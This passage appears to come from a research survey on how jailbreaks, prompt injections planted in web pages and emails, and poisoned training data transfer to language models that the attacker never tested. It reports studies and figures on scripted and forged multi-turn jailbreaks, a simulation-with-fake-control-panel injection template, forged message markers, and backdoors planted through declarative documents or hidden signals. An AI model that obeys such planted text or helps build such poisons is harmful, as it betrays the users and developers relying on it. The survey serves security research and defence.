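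Poetry works in a similar way. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues sent harmful requests in verse to 25 models, without tailoring the poems to any of them. Poems they wrote themselves succeeded 62% of the time on average. They also had a language model turn a much larger set of harmful prose requests into verse with one fixed instruction, and about 43% of those succeeded.

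### Scripted conversations

An attacker can work up to a harmful request over several messages, so that no single message looks bad enough to refuse. In many multi-turn attacks, each message depends on the model's last reply, which makes them closed-loop. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write all the user's messages in advance.

Both the attacking model and the surrogate were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. During training, the program sent each script to the surrogate one message at a time, and another model graded the final answer:

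score = ½ *a*(κ + δ)

Here *a* measures how well the answer matches the original harmful request, κ how fully it complies, and δ how detailed it is, each from 0 to 1. A detailed answer therefore scores zero if the question has drifted into something harmless. Training then made high-scoring scripts more likely.

Training an attacker only for success tends to make it repeat the same trick. Song and colleagues therefore gave a bonus to scripts that worked well enough and differed in tactics or wording from others for the same request. One training run cost about $24 in fees for the grading models, and the trained attacker wrote a script in 0.05 seconds.

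The researchers then sent scripts unchanged to commercial models, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. On Claude Opus 4.6, the first script succeeded 13.2% of the time, and at least one of ten scripts succeeded for 52.8% of requests. They compared settings for the attack on Llama, not on the commercial models, so this is closer to a true open-loop test than most.

The variety seems to have helped. SEMA, an earlier method that uses the same score but no bonus for variety, also jailbroke Llama on 98.1% of requests within ten attempts, but it reached only 24.5% on Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional settings and Claude to requests for step-by-step instructions, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's weakness is better off with a mixed set of scripts. However, SEMA did better than the more varied method on GPT-5-mini with another set of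 requests.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sends the target a single input containing an invented conversation, in which the assistant appears to have been cooperating, followed by the harmful request. A search program developed these conversations on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The program made up to 100 attempts per request, graded each answer from 0 to 5, and used the more successful conversations as examples for later ones.

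When the researchers put the same content into one user message instead of forging assistant replies, the share of fully harmful answers across four open models fell from 90% to 29%. The models apparently processed the forged replies as their own earlier output and kept their answers consistent with them. This attack therefore needs an interface that lets the user supply the assistant's earlier messages, which many developer interfaces allow but ordinary chat windows don't.

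Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 conversations that had received the top score on gpt-oss-120B and replayed them word for word on other models. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7. Sharing a developer with gpt-oss-120B might have made GPT-5 more vulnerable, but that can't explain the equal result on Google's model.

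How well a jailbreak transfers can depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Conversations developed on gpt-oss-120B worked on the smaller gpt-oss-20B 72% of the time, but those developed on gpt-oss-20B worked on gpt-oss-120B only 24% of the time. Conversations developed on Qwen3-8B, the easiest of the four open models to break, worked on gpt-oss-120B just 2% of the time. Attacks that overcome strong safety training seem to work on weaker models too, whereas attacks developed on weak models may not have needed to overcome such training.

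### Why the rates differ

The main results from 2026 look inconsistent at first:

| Attack | Source model | Target model | Attempts per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRA+ | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4.1 | – | 46.7% |
| SRA+ | Vicuna 7B | GPT-5 | – | 18.67% |
| JailBound | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 20.8% |
| JailBound | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-9B | 1 | 43.9% |
| CoFiBreak | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 13.2% |
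| CoFiBreak | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 52.8% |
| CoFiBreak | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 10.7% |
| CoFiBreak | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5-mini | 10 | 35.2% |
| CoFiBreak | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 45.3% |
| CoFiBreak | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 89.9% |
| ContextualJailbreak | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 | 1 | 70.0% |
| ContextualJailbreak | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 70.0% |
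| ContextualJailbreak | gpt-oss-120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 17.5% |

The number of attempts explains some of the differences in success rates. CoFiBreak's rate on Claude is 13.2% with a single attempt and 52.8% with multiple attempts, compared with 17.5% for ContextualJailbreak.

ContextualJailbreak's figures also leave out the attacker's failures on the surrogate, because the study replayed only conversations that had fully succeeded there. CoFiBreak's figures cover every request in the test set. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request may not find a conversation that works even on the surrogate.

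The definition of success differs too. ContextualJailbreak counts a score of 4 out of 5 as a success, which means the answer is nearly complete and a competent person could use it with some further research. If only a score of 5 counts, its rate on GPT-5 drops from 70% to 17.5%, about the same as SRA+. gpt-oss-120B gave these scores and was also the surrogate. The search therefore favoured conversations whose answers this judge rated highly, and another judge might give them lower scores.

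Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. Against Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak did much better on AdvBench, the requests Zou and colleagues released with GCG, than on HarmBench. Its AdvBench success rate was 27.9% on the first attempt and 71.0% within ten. The attacking model had trained on most of the AdvBench requests, so the HarmBench figures are a better guide to how it handles new ones. But against GPT-5-mini, CoFiBreak did worse on AdvBench than on HarmBench, so familiarity with the requests can't fully explain the difference.

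These differences make it risky to rank developers by one study. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's safety training resists this kind of attack much better than OpenAI's or Google's, and their results support that conclusion for forged conversations. But CoFiBreak succeeded more often on Claude Opus 4.6 than on GPT-5-mini with both sets of requests. The two studies didn't test the same models, but a developer's training may well protect against one kind of conversation and not another.

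### Old jailbreaks on new models

An attacker can also reuse a jailbreak published years ago for a different model. This takes almost no effort, but its success varies enormously. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested a collection of older, manually written prompts on two open models from 2025. For every request to Qwen3-8B, at least one of the prompts worked, but they worked for only 8% of requests to gpt-oss-120B.

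On some models, an old jailbreak succeeds less often than a plain request. In Lian and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1, hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time, while plain requests succeeded 16.3% of the time. OpenAI may have trained the model to recognise well-known jailbreaks, in which case using one would make the model more likely to refuse a request it might otherwise have answered. On GPT-5, neither approach succeeded on any request.

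A newer model isn't always harder to break, even when it comes from the same developer. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Max, from January 2025, and Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released later that year. All five recipes that need no feedback worked better on the newer model:

| Recipe | What it does to the request | Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | Presents it as a programming task | 69.5% | 80.0% |
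| Flip | Rearranges the text | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| PAP | Adds persuasive arguments | 61.5% | 66.0% |
| CipherChat | Writes it in a cipher | 13.0% | 50.0% |
| MultiJail | Translates it into another language | 18.0% | 28.0% |

The newer model may be better at reading ciphers and scrambled text, which would make it more useful to everyone, including attackers. Or Alibaba may have filtered requests to Qwen2.5-Max, which was available only through the company's own service, whereas anyone can download Qwen3-235B. Either way, attackers have good reason to try old methods on a new model before developing new ones.

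### Does meaning transfer better than strings?

On the evidence so far, attacks that rely on meaning usually transfer better. Lian and colleagues compared one such attack, SRA, with GCG on a pair of older models, allowing one minute of search per request. GCG's prompts worked on Vicuna 7B for 73.7% of requests, but the same prompts worked on Vicuna 13B only 5.2% of the time. SRA's prompts worked 97.5% of the time on the 7B model and 87.9% on the 13B. One minute is short for GCG, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

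The pattern also holds on recent commercial models. Song and colleagues tested ADV-LLM, a trained generator of adversarial suffixes, alongside their own CoFiBreak scripts. Within ten attempts, ADV-LLM jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B on 95.0% of HarmBench requests, almost as many as CoFiBreak. On Claude Opus 4.6, ADV-LLM succeeded on 3.1%, compared with 52.8% for CoFiBreak.

A likely reason is that developers train all their models to understand stories, follow instructions and keep a conversation coherent, so any capable target should have the abilities that an attack of this kind depends on. No developer trains a model to respond to a particular string of gibberish, so such a string works on another model only if that model happens to share the surrogate's quirk. Gibberish is also easy to detect. When Lian and colleagues added a filter that rejects improbable text, GCG's success rate on Vicuna 7B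 fell from 73.7% to zero, while SRA's barely changed.

But a readable attack can still transfer badly. Xu and colleagues made jailbreaks on four models and tried them on three others, all fairly small open models. PAP's persuasive prompts succeeded 35.8% of the time, but GPTFuzzer's variations on readable templates succeeded only 7.8% of the time. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a prompt template with an optimised string, had the highest success rate, at 43.4%.

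LLM-Adaptive's lead may have more to do with those small targets than with strings. In a separate test where the attacker could adapt to each target, LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to Gemini 2.0 Flash. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and hides them inside harmless-looking tasks, reached 79.5% and 27.0% on the same two models.

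## Can instructions planted in web pages and files hijack agents the attacker has never tested?

Instructions planted in web pages and files can hijack agents the attacker has never tested. Unlike a jailbreaker, who talks to the target model, someone who plants instructions in a web page may never learn which agent read them, what its user had asked for, or whether they had any effect. In tests from late 2025 and 2026, the success rate of injections fixed in advance ranged from under 1% to more than half of attempts, depending on the target model and how researchers chose the injections.

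### How a planted instruction takes over an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, an example Anthropic uses in its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1. The agent calls an email tool, and the software running the agent adds the text of each message to the model's input, after the developer's system prompt and the user's request. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The model's next action depends on the whole input. Labels mark where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to treat the email purely as information. If it treats the planted instruction as a request from the user, it forwards the messages.

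In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) distinguishes two goals an attacker may have. In a tool hijack, the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, as with the forwarded messages. In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the call its user wanted but includes a detail the attacker supplied, such as a fake item on a bill.

An attacker can email the same instructions to a thousand inboxes, or put them on a public page and wait for agents to fetch them. Anthropic notes in its report on Claude Opus 5 that real attackers typically don't know the deployment they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

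### A contest with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or home automation, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario had an ordinary user request, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action for the agent to take. In one, the attacker's text went into a marketing email, and the harmful action was to mark an urgent deadline email as read and leave it out of the agent's summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether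 the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it.

Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

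The concealment rule lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the final answer. An attacker who doesn't care whether the user finds out later would have succeeded about twice as often against this model.

In other ways the contest favoured attackers, and it wasn't open-loop. Participants read the conversation before writing their text, knew the exact action the agent had to take, saw how it responded and could try again. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent. But many attempts were experiments towards a better attack, so a finished attack could succeed much more often than the average attempt.

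### Rerunning the successful attacks

To measure transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran these on 15 models: the original 13, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. They didn't run the computer-use scenarios on models that can't read images.

The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates include reruns on the model where an attack first worked, which matters most for Opus 4.5 because it had only about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that first worked on Opus 4.5 worked again, so attacks that first worked on other models succeeded on it no more than about 1.7% of the time.

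Nobody in the contest could practise on Gemini 3 Pro, so it gives a cleaner open-loop result. The attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models in an earlier Gray Swan contest.

Transfer depended heavily on where an attack had first worked:

| Model where the attacks first worked | Attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
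|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

### One template in 21 scenarios

Some attacks worked in other scenarios and on other models with hardly any rewriting. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of successful attacks that had nearly the same wording and covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Their shared template presents the agent's surroundings as a simulation and adds a fake control panel for running it. The model then tends to treat instructions in the panel as if they came from someone with special authority.

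One participant wrote all 63. The group contains only successes, so we can't tell from it how often the template failed. The broader tactic of presenting a task as a simulation, game or piece of fiction succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, barely above the contest's average, so a template that works in many places may still fail most of the time.

The tactics that transferred best in the reruns used forged structure. They were fake messages from the user or assistant, fake markers that seem to end one part of the input and begin another, and text formatted like a tool call. Each succeeded about 30% of the time. Forged assistant replies also made ContextualJailbreak's invented conversations effective.

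### Is the hardest model the best place to practise?

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit weaknesses most models share, while attacks on weaker models often use simpler tricks that fail on other models. CAISI, the US government institute that helped with the analysis, points out the same difference in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. If they are right, an open-loop attacker should develop attacks against the most resistant model available.

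The TRAP benchmark can be used to test this because every model faced the same injections. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) used copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injection templates. The templates mixed known jailbreak methods with persuasion tactics, such as claiming that other people have already agreed. They counted an injection as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link, because the attacker would control the next page.

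They ran all 630 combinations on six models:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Injections that worked | Average share of those that also worked on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% | 68.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61% | 27% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% | 39.1% |

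The fewer injections worked on a model, the more widely they transferred. Part of this is simple arithmetic. If *A* and *B* are the sets of injections that worked on two models, the transfer rates in the two directions are

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*| and |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|

Seventy-one injections worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. That is 89% of the 80 that worked on GPT-5, but only 26% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The percentages differ only because more injections worked on DeepSeek-R1.

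Results from Llama 4 Maverick also cast doubt on the idea that safety training makes a model a good source of transferable injections. The model completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so many injections may have failed because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out. Yet the injections that worked on it transferred slightly better than those that worked on Claude. Any model on which few injections work can filter for ones that transfer, whatever the reason the others fail.

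Testing injections first on a model that few of them work on can still help an attacker. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, 90% of the injections that had worked on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 39% of those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1 and 20% of the full set. An attacker who can plant only one text would therefore do better with one that worked on GPT-5. But GPT-5's shorter list contained only 72 injections that worked on Claude, while DeepSeek-R1's contained 107, so an attacker who can plant hundreds might prefer DeepSeek-R1's list even though most of the injections on it fail on Claude.

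In the Gray Swan contest each model had its own collection of attacks, so the same arithmetic can't explain the whole pattern. None of the many attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and that is probably not due to chance. But the high transfer rates from Opus 4.5 are less certain than they look, because they are based on only 44 attacks. At that sample size, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger if a few participants wrote most of the attacks, which is plausible, since the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the contest's activity.

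The choice of scenarios may also have helped these attacks work on other models. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios in the main rounds. If those were the easiest scenarios, attacks from them would do well on almost any model. A fairer test would compare attacks developed against different models in the same scenarios.

Participants could also reuse ideas across models. Someone might break Gemini first, then refine the text until it worked on Opus 4.5. The result would count as an Opus attack, although an earlier version had already worked on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse may have inflated the transfer rates.

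*SEAL* (2026) describes computer-optimised text planted in an agent's tools. Text optimised on a Qwen model transferred well to Llama models, but text optimised on a Llama model transferred less well to Qwen models. The researchers suggest that attacks generalise better when they are optimised on a more resistant model. However, they also found Llama models easier to attack in general, which could produce this pattern even if both models were equally good for optimising attacks.

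So an attack that works on a robust model is more likely to work on other models than one that works on a weak model. The evidence doesn't establish that attacks that work on robust models exploit a deeper weakness.

### Old attacks on new targets

Russinovich replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject on models that had not been used to create them. In that 2025 contest, people tried to make an email assistant send a message of their choosing, and 2,018 different texts among the 461,640 submissions fully succeeded. About 7% of the replays worked on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that the contestants had never targeted, and 7.6% of a slightly smaller set worked on Qwen3-30B.

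Attacks also transferred only modestly between the contest's own two models. When a team sent the same text to both under the same defence, texts that succeeded on one model also succeeded on the other 14.3% of the time. Teams chose which texts to resend, so this estimate may be biased.

The low success rate on gpt-oss-20b was largely due to the wording of the prompt. The contest's scenario contained two warnings against following instructions in emails, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. When Russinovich removed both in a test of 256 replays, the success rate rose from 7.0% to 25.4%. With either warning left in, it stayed near the original level. In 73% of the failed attacks Russinovich analysed, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it, so it had detected the attack.

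Forged conversation turns and tool calls accounted for at least 90% of the successes on both models. Sixty-two texts worked on both, whereas about eight would have if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. Encodings and other disguises meant to evade detectors transferred only about 0.4% of the time. Many contestants had tailored their texts to the contest's detectors, which didn't help against a target without them.

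This 7% and TRAP's 82.5% measure different things. Korgul and colleagues changed the model but kept the website, task and agent software the same, and the agent only had to click. Russinovich's targets had to send a particular email despite explicit warnings. An attacker who has never seen the target should expect the surrounding software and prompt to differ, as well as the model.

Anthropic's report on Opus 5 gives results for much newer models. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest with 28 new scenarios, selected because they transferred well between models:

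| Target model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The less capable GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna within 15 attempts. Anthropic was comparing its own models with competitors', but it tested its own without additional safeguards, while the competitors' models may have had some.

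If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others, so repeated attempts at a hard one tend to all fail.

Claude Fable 5.1 does even better on this benchmark, according to Anthropic. But these results may measure resistance to old attacks better than resistance to new ones. After the contest with 464 participants, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models, and developers may have trained later models to resist similar ones.

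### What an attacker working blind would lack

A contestant who wanted an agent to mark a particular email as read could look up the email's identifier in the conversation. An outsider would have to find or guess that identifier and the names of the agent's tools, which hinders some goals more than others. TRAP's injections needed no such details because they aimed to make the agent click a button, which almost any web agent can do.

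Not knowing the user's task is a smaller obstacle. In *ObliInjection* (2025), researchers optimised planted text on ten tasks, and it succeeded about 96% to 98% of the time on average on 90 others from the same dataset. Korgul and colleagues tried mentioning the user's likely purpose in two TRAP tasks. This changed at most a fifth of the wording and raised average success from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food-delivery site. An attacker can often guess that purpose from the page, since an agent that opens a calendar event is probably looking for the event's details.

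Layout is harder to get right without testing. On the copy of Gmail, the same 35 injections worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7 46% of the time with a button but 6% with a link. On the copy of LinkedIn, injections worked 52% of the time in a profile's "About" section and 4% in a random post. An attacker could find such differences by testing on a surrogate agent, but the target agent might read the page differently.

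The evidence conflicts on whether attacks optimised on small surrogate models transfer to frontier models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested automated attacks on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. Some carried over to new tasks and even new domains, but those optimised on small open models didn't transfer to frontier models such as GPT-5. *SEAL* found that its best kind of planted text, also optimised on small surrogates, still worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. But *SEAL* planted the text in the agent's tools, so an attacker who controls only a web page can't assume the same result.

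The attacker also can't see whether the injection disrupts the user's task, and a disruption might alert the user. *Learning to Inject* (2026) tested text optimised on GPT-5-nano against five other models. When the text had one fixed goal on a banking site, the agents still completed their users' tasks almost as often as usual. They completed fewer when the text had to work across several sites and goals.

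Finally, an attacker without access to the target can't see which injections fail and revise them. In *IterInject* (2026), revising injections in response to feedback raised the success rate from near zero to between 33% and 90%, depending on the model.

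## Does poisoned data work on models its author will never see?

Poisoned data can work on models that didn't exist when its author wrote it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers planted backdoors in language models using only training text and no knowledge of the models' design. A few hundred documents were enough for simple behaviours, but behaviours that survive later training into an assistant or agent have so far taken many more.

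Data poisoning is the most naturally open-loop attack, because the attacker fixes the poison before there is a target model to query. The attacker also doesn't know how large the model will be, how much clean text it will be trained on alongside the poison, or what further training will follow.

Early poisons were tied to one network. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that slightly alters correctly labelled images until a particular network represents them almost as it represents a chosen target picture. A classifier trained on top of that network then gives the target the poisons' label. The match tends to break on another network, which represents the images differently. In 2019, Zhu, Huang and colleagues introduced the "convex polytope" attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons in the representations of many surrogate networks at once.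 If a classifier with a flat boundary gives all the poisons the same label, it also gives that label to anything inside the shape they form. The target is more likely to stay inside that shape on an unfamiliar network than to keep an exact match with a poison. The attack succeeded more than half the time with 1% of the training set poisoned. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) moved the target to the centre of the shape, where differences between networks matter less. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) simulated several steps of training on many surrogates, and its poisons also worked on a commercial Google service that trains classifiers for customers. Each of these attacks changed how an image classifier labelled one chosen picture, but attacks on language models have since planted much broader behaviour.

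### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. At 0.1%, a common figure in earlier work, an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens of a 260-billion-token training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents.

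"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For each model, 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents were scattered through the text at random. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double the usual amount of text. Every combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

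Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text looks improbable. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. 100 documents weren't enough to make the backdoor work at any size.

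The 250 poisoned documents totaled 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times larger for the smallest.

The same pattern held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula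 they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly with the size of the dataset, *n*, roughly as log log *n*.

This removes one unknown for an open-loop attacker, who doesn't need to guess how much clean data the developer will use. But gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't turn the 72 models into assistants or try to plant anything as complicated as a harmful action by an agent. Their largest model is also small by current standards.

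They found that later clean training can weaken a backdoor. The switch to German faded slowly as Pythia trained on more clean text, and much faster when they fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and on Pythia similar training cut it almost to zero. That training directly opposed the planted behaviour, though. Safety training should do the same to a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, but it may not affect a behaviour that its designers didn't think of.

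### Planting an action in an agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make a command-line agent download and run a script from an attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through three stages of clean training: imitating good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The researchers wrote the poison as if they knew nothing about the model's design, its other data or the format of its conversations.

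The study compared two kinds of poisoned data. Demonstrations were imitation transcripts in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and change logs, that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The study also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would later have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers.

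These are the results for the largest model after all three stages. An attack counts as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries:

| Trigger | Demonstrations | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Company name in a file path | 3.2% | 92.7% |

Declarations suit an attacker who can't know the format of the finished model's conversations, because they don't have to resemble those conversations as demonstrations do. Hu and colleagues spread their demonstrations over 32 public formats, but the agent ended up using a different one. They suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but contains nothing that would correct a false "fact" the model picked up earlier. The backdoor barely showed in the raw model and emerged only after clean training had taught the model to act as an agent.

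Larger models were more vulnerable. With declarations and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text, so the extra clean data that normally comes with size can't have affected this trend. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. A developer who ran only those tests would therefore have had no warning.

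However, 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with the rare-string trigger and one random seed. Success fell from 20.0% with the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably planted gibberish, but they rarely made a fully trained agent take the intended action. The file-path trigger might do much better at this level, but we can't estimate how much better from the 92.7% result.

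The result also seems to depend on the random seed, which an attacker can't choose. The 10.5% in the table is an average over three seeds, one of which gave 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged less than 6%.

Fine-tuning may weaken a planted opinion even when a planted rule would survive it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models with claims that one company's products were better than a rival's. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, so the larger models in this study were more resistant to lasting poisoning.

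Hu and colleagues found the opposite. The variety of the poison may partly explain the difference. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts many times in each experiment, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles. The trigger may also matter, because clean conversations constantly draw on a model's general way of answering questions but seldom, if ever, contain the attacker's trigger.

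### Signals hidden in harmless data

A careful reader might notice something odd in one of these documents, but other poisons never mention the behaviour they plant. In subliminal learning, first reported in 2025, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else. A "student" model fine-tuned on the sequences often starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

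This works well only if the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen teacher write a million sequences and trained two students on them. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student built on a Llama model did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

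*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and training on the numbers makes the student reproduce that vector. Part of the vector is specific to one model, so it does little to help another model predict the numbers. An attacker who uses number sequences therefore has to know the target's base model. That is a serious obstacle if the target is a new model trained from scratch, but less of one if the target is a company's fine-tuned version of a popular open model.

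The developer's training settings also matter. With 25,800 sequences, a student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training changed only a very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the original ones. The attacker can't see which method the developer will choose, but can compensate by supplying more data. With 500,000 different sequences, the preference transferred strongly under both methods.

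### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted this idea to work across model families. Their teacher also has a secret instruction, such as to love the United Kingdom, but it writes short answers to ordinary requests instead of the numbers that earlier teachers wrote. Two filters then remove any answer that mentions or hints at the target. One searches for about a hundred telltale patterns, and the other uses an AI judge, informed of how the attack works, to check every answer three times. The remaining data appears only to teach a model to be brief.

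Poisoned data written by Google's Gemma-3 passed on the intended preference to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several open models, though the strength of the effect was hard to predict. After training on the dataset favouring Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers to questions about its favourite, Llama-3.1-8B in 74% and Gemma-4-12B in only 6%, even though a Gemma model had written the data. Training on matching clean datasets gave 0% for all three.

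Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences that work on the data itself, and none of them stopped the attack consistently. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 named the exact target after three of these treatments. The first is a control that removes examples at random:

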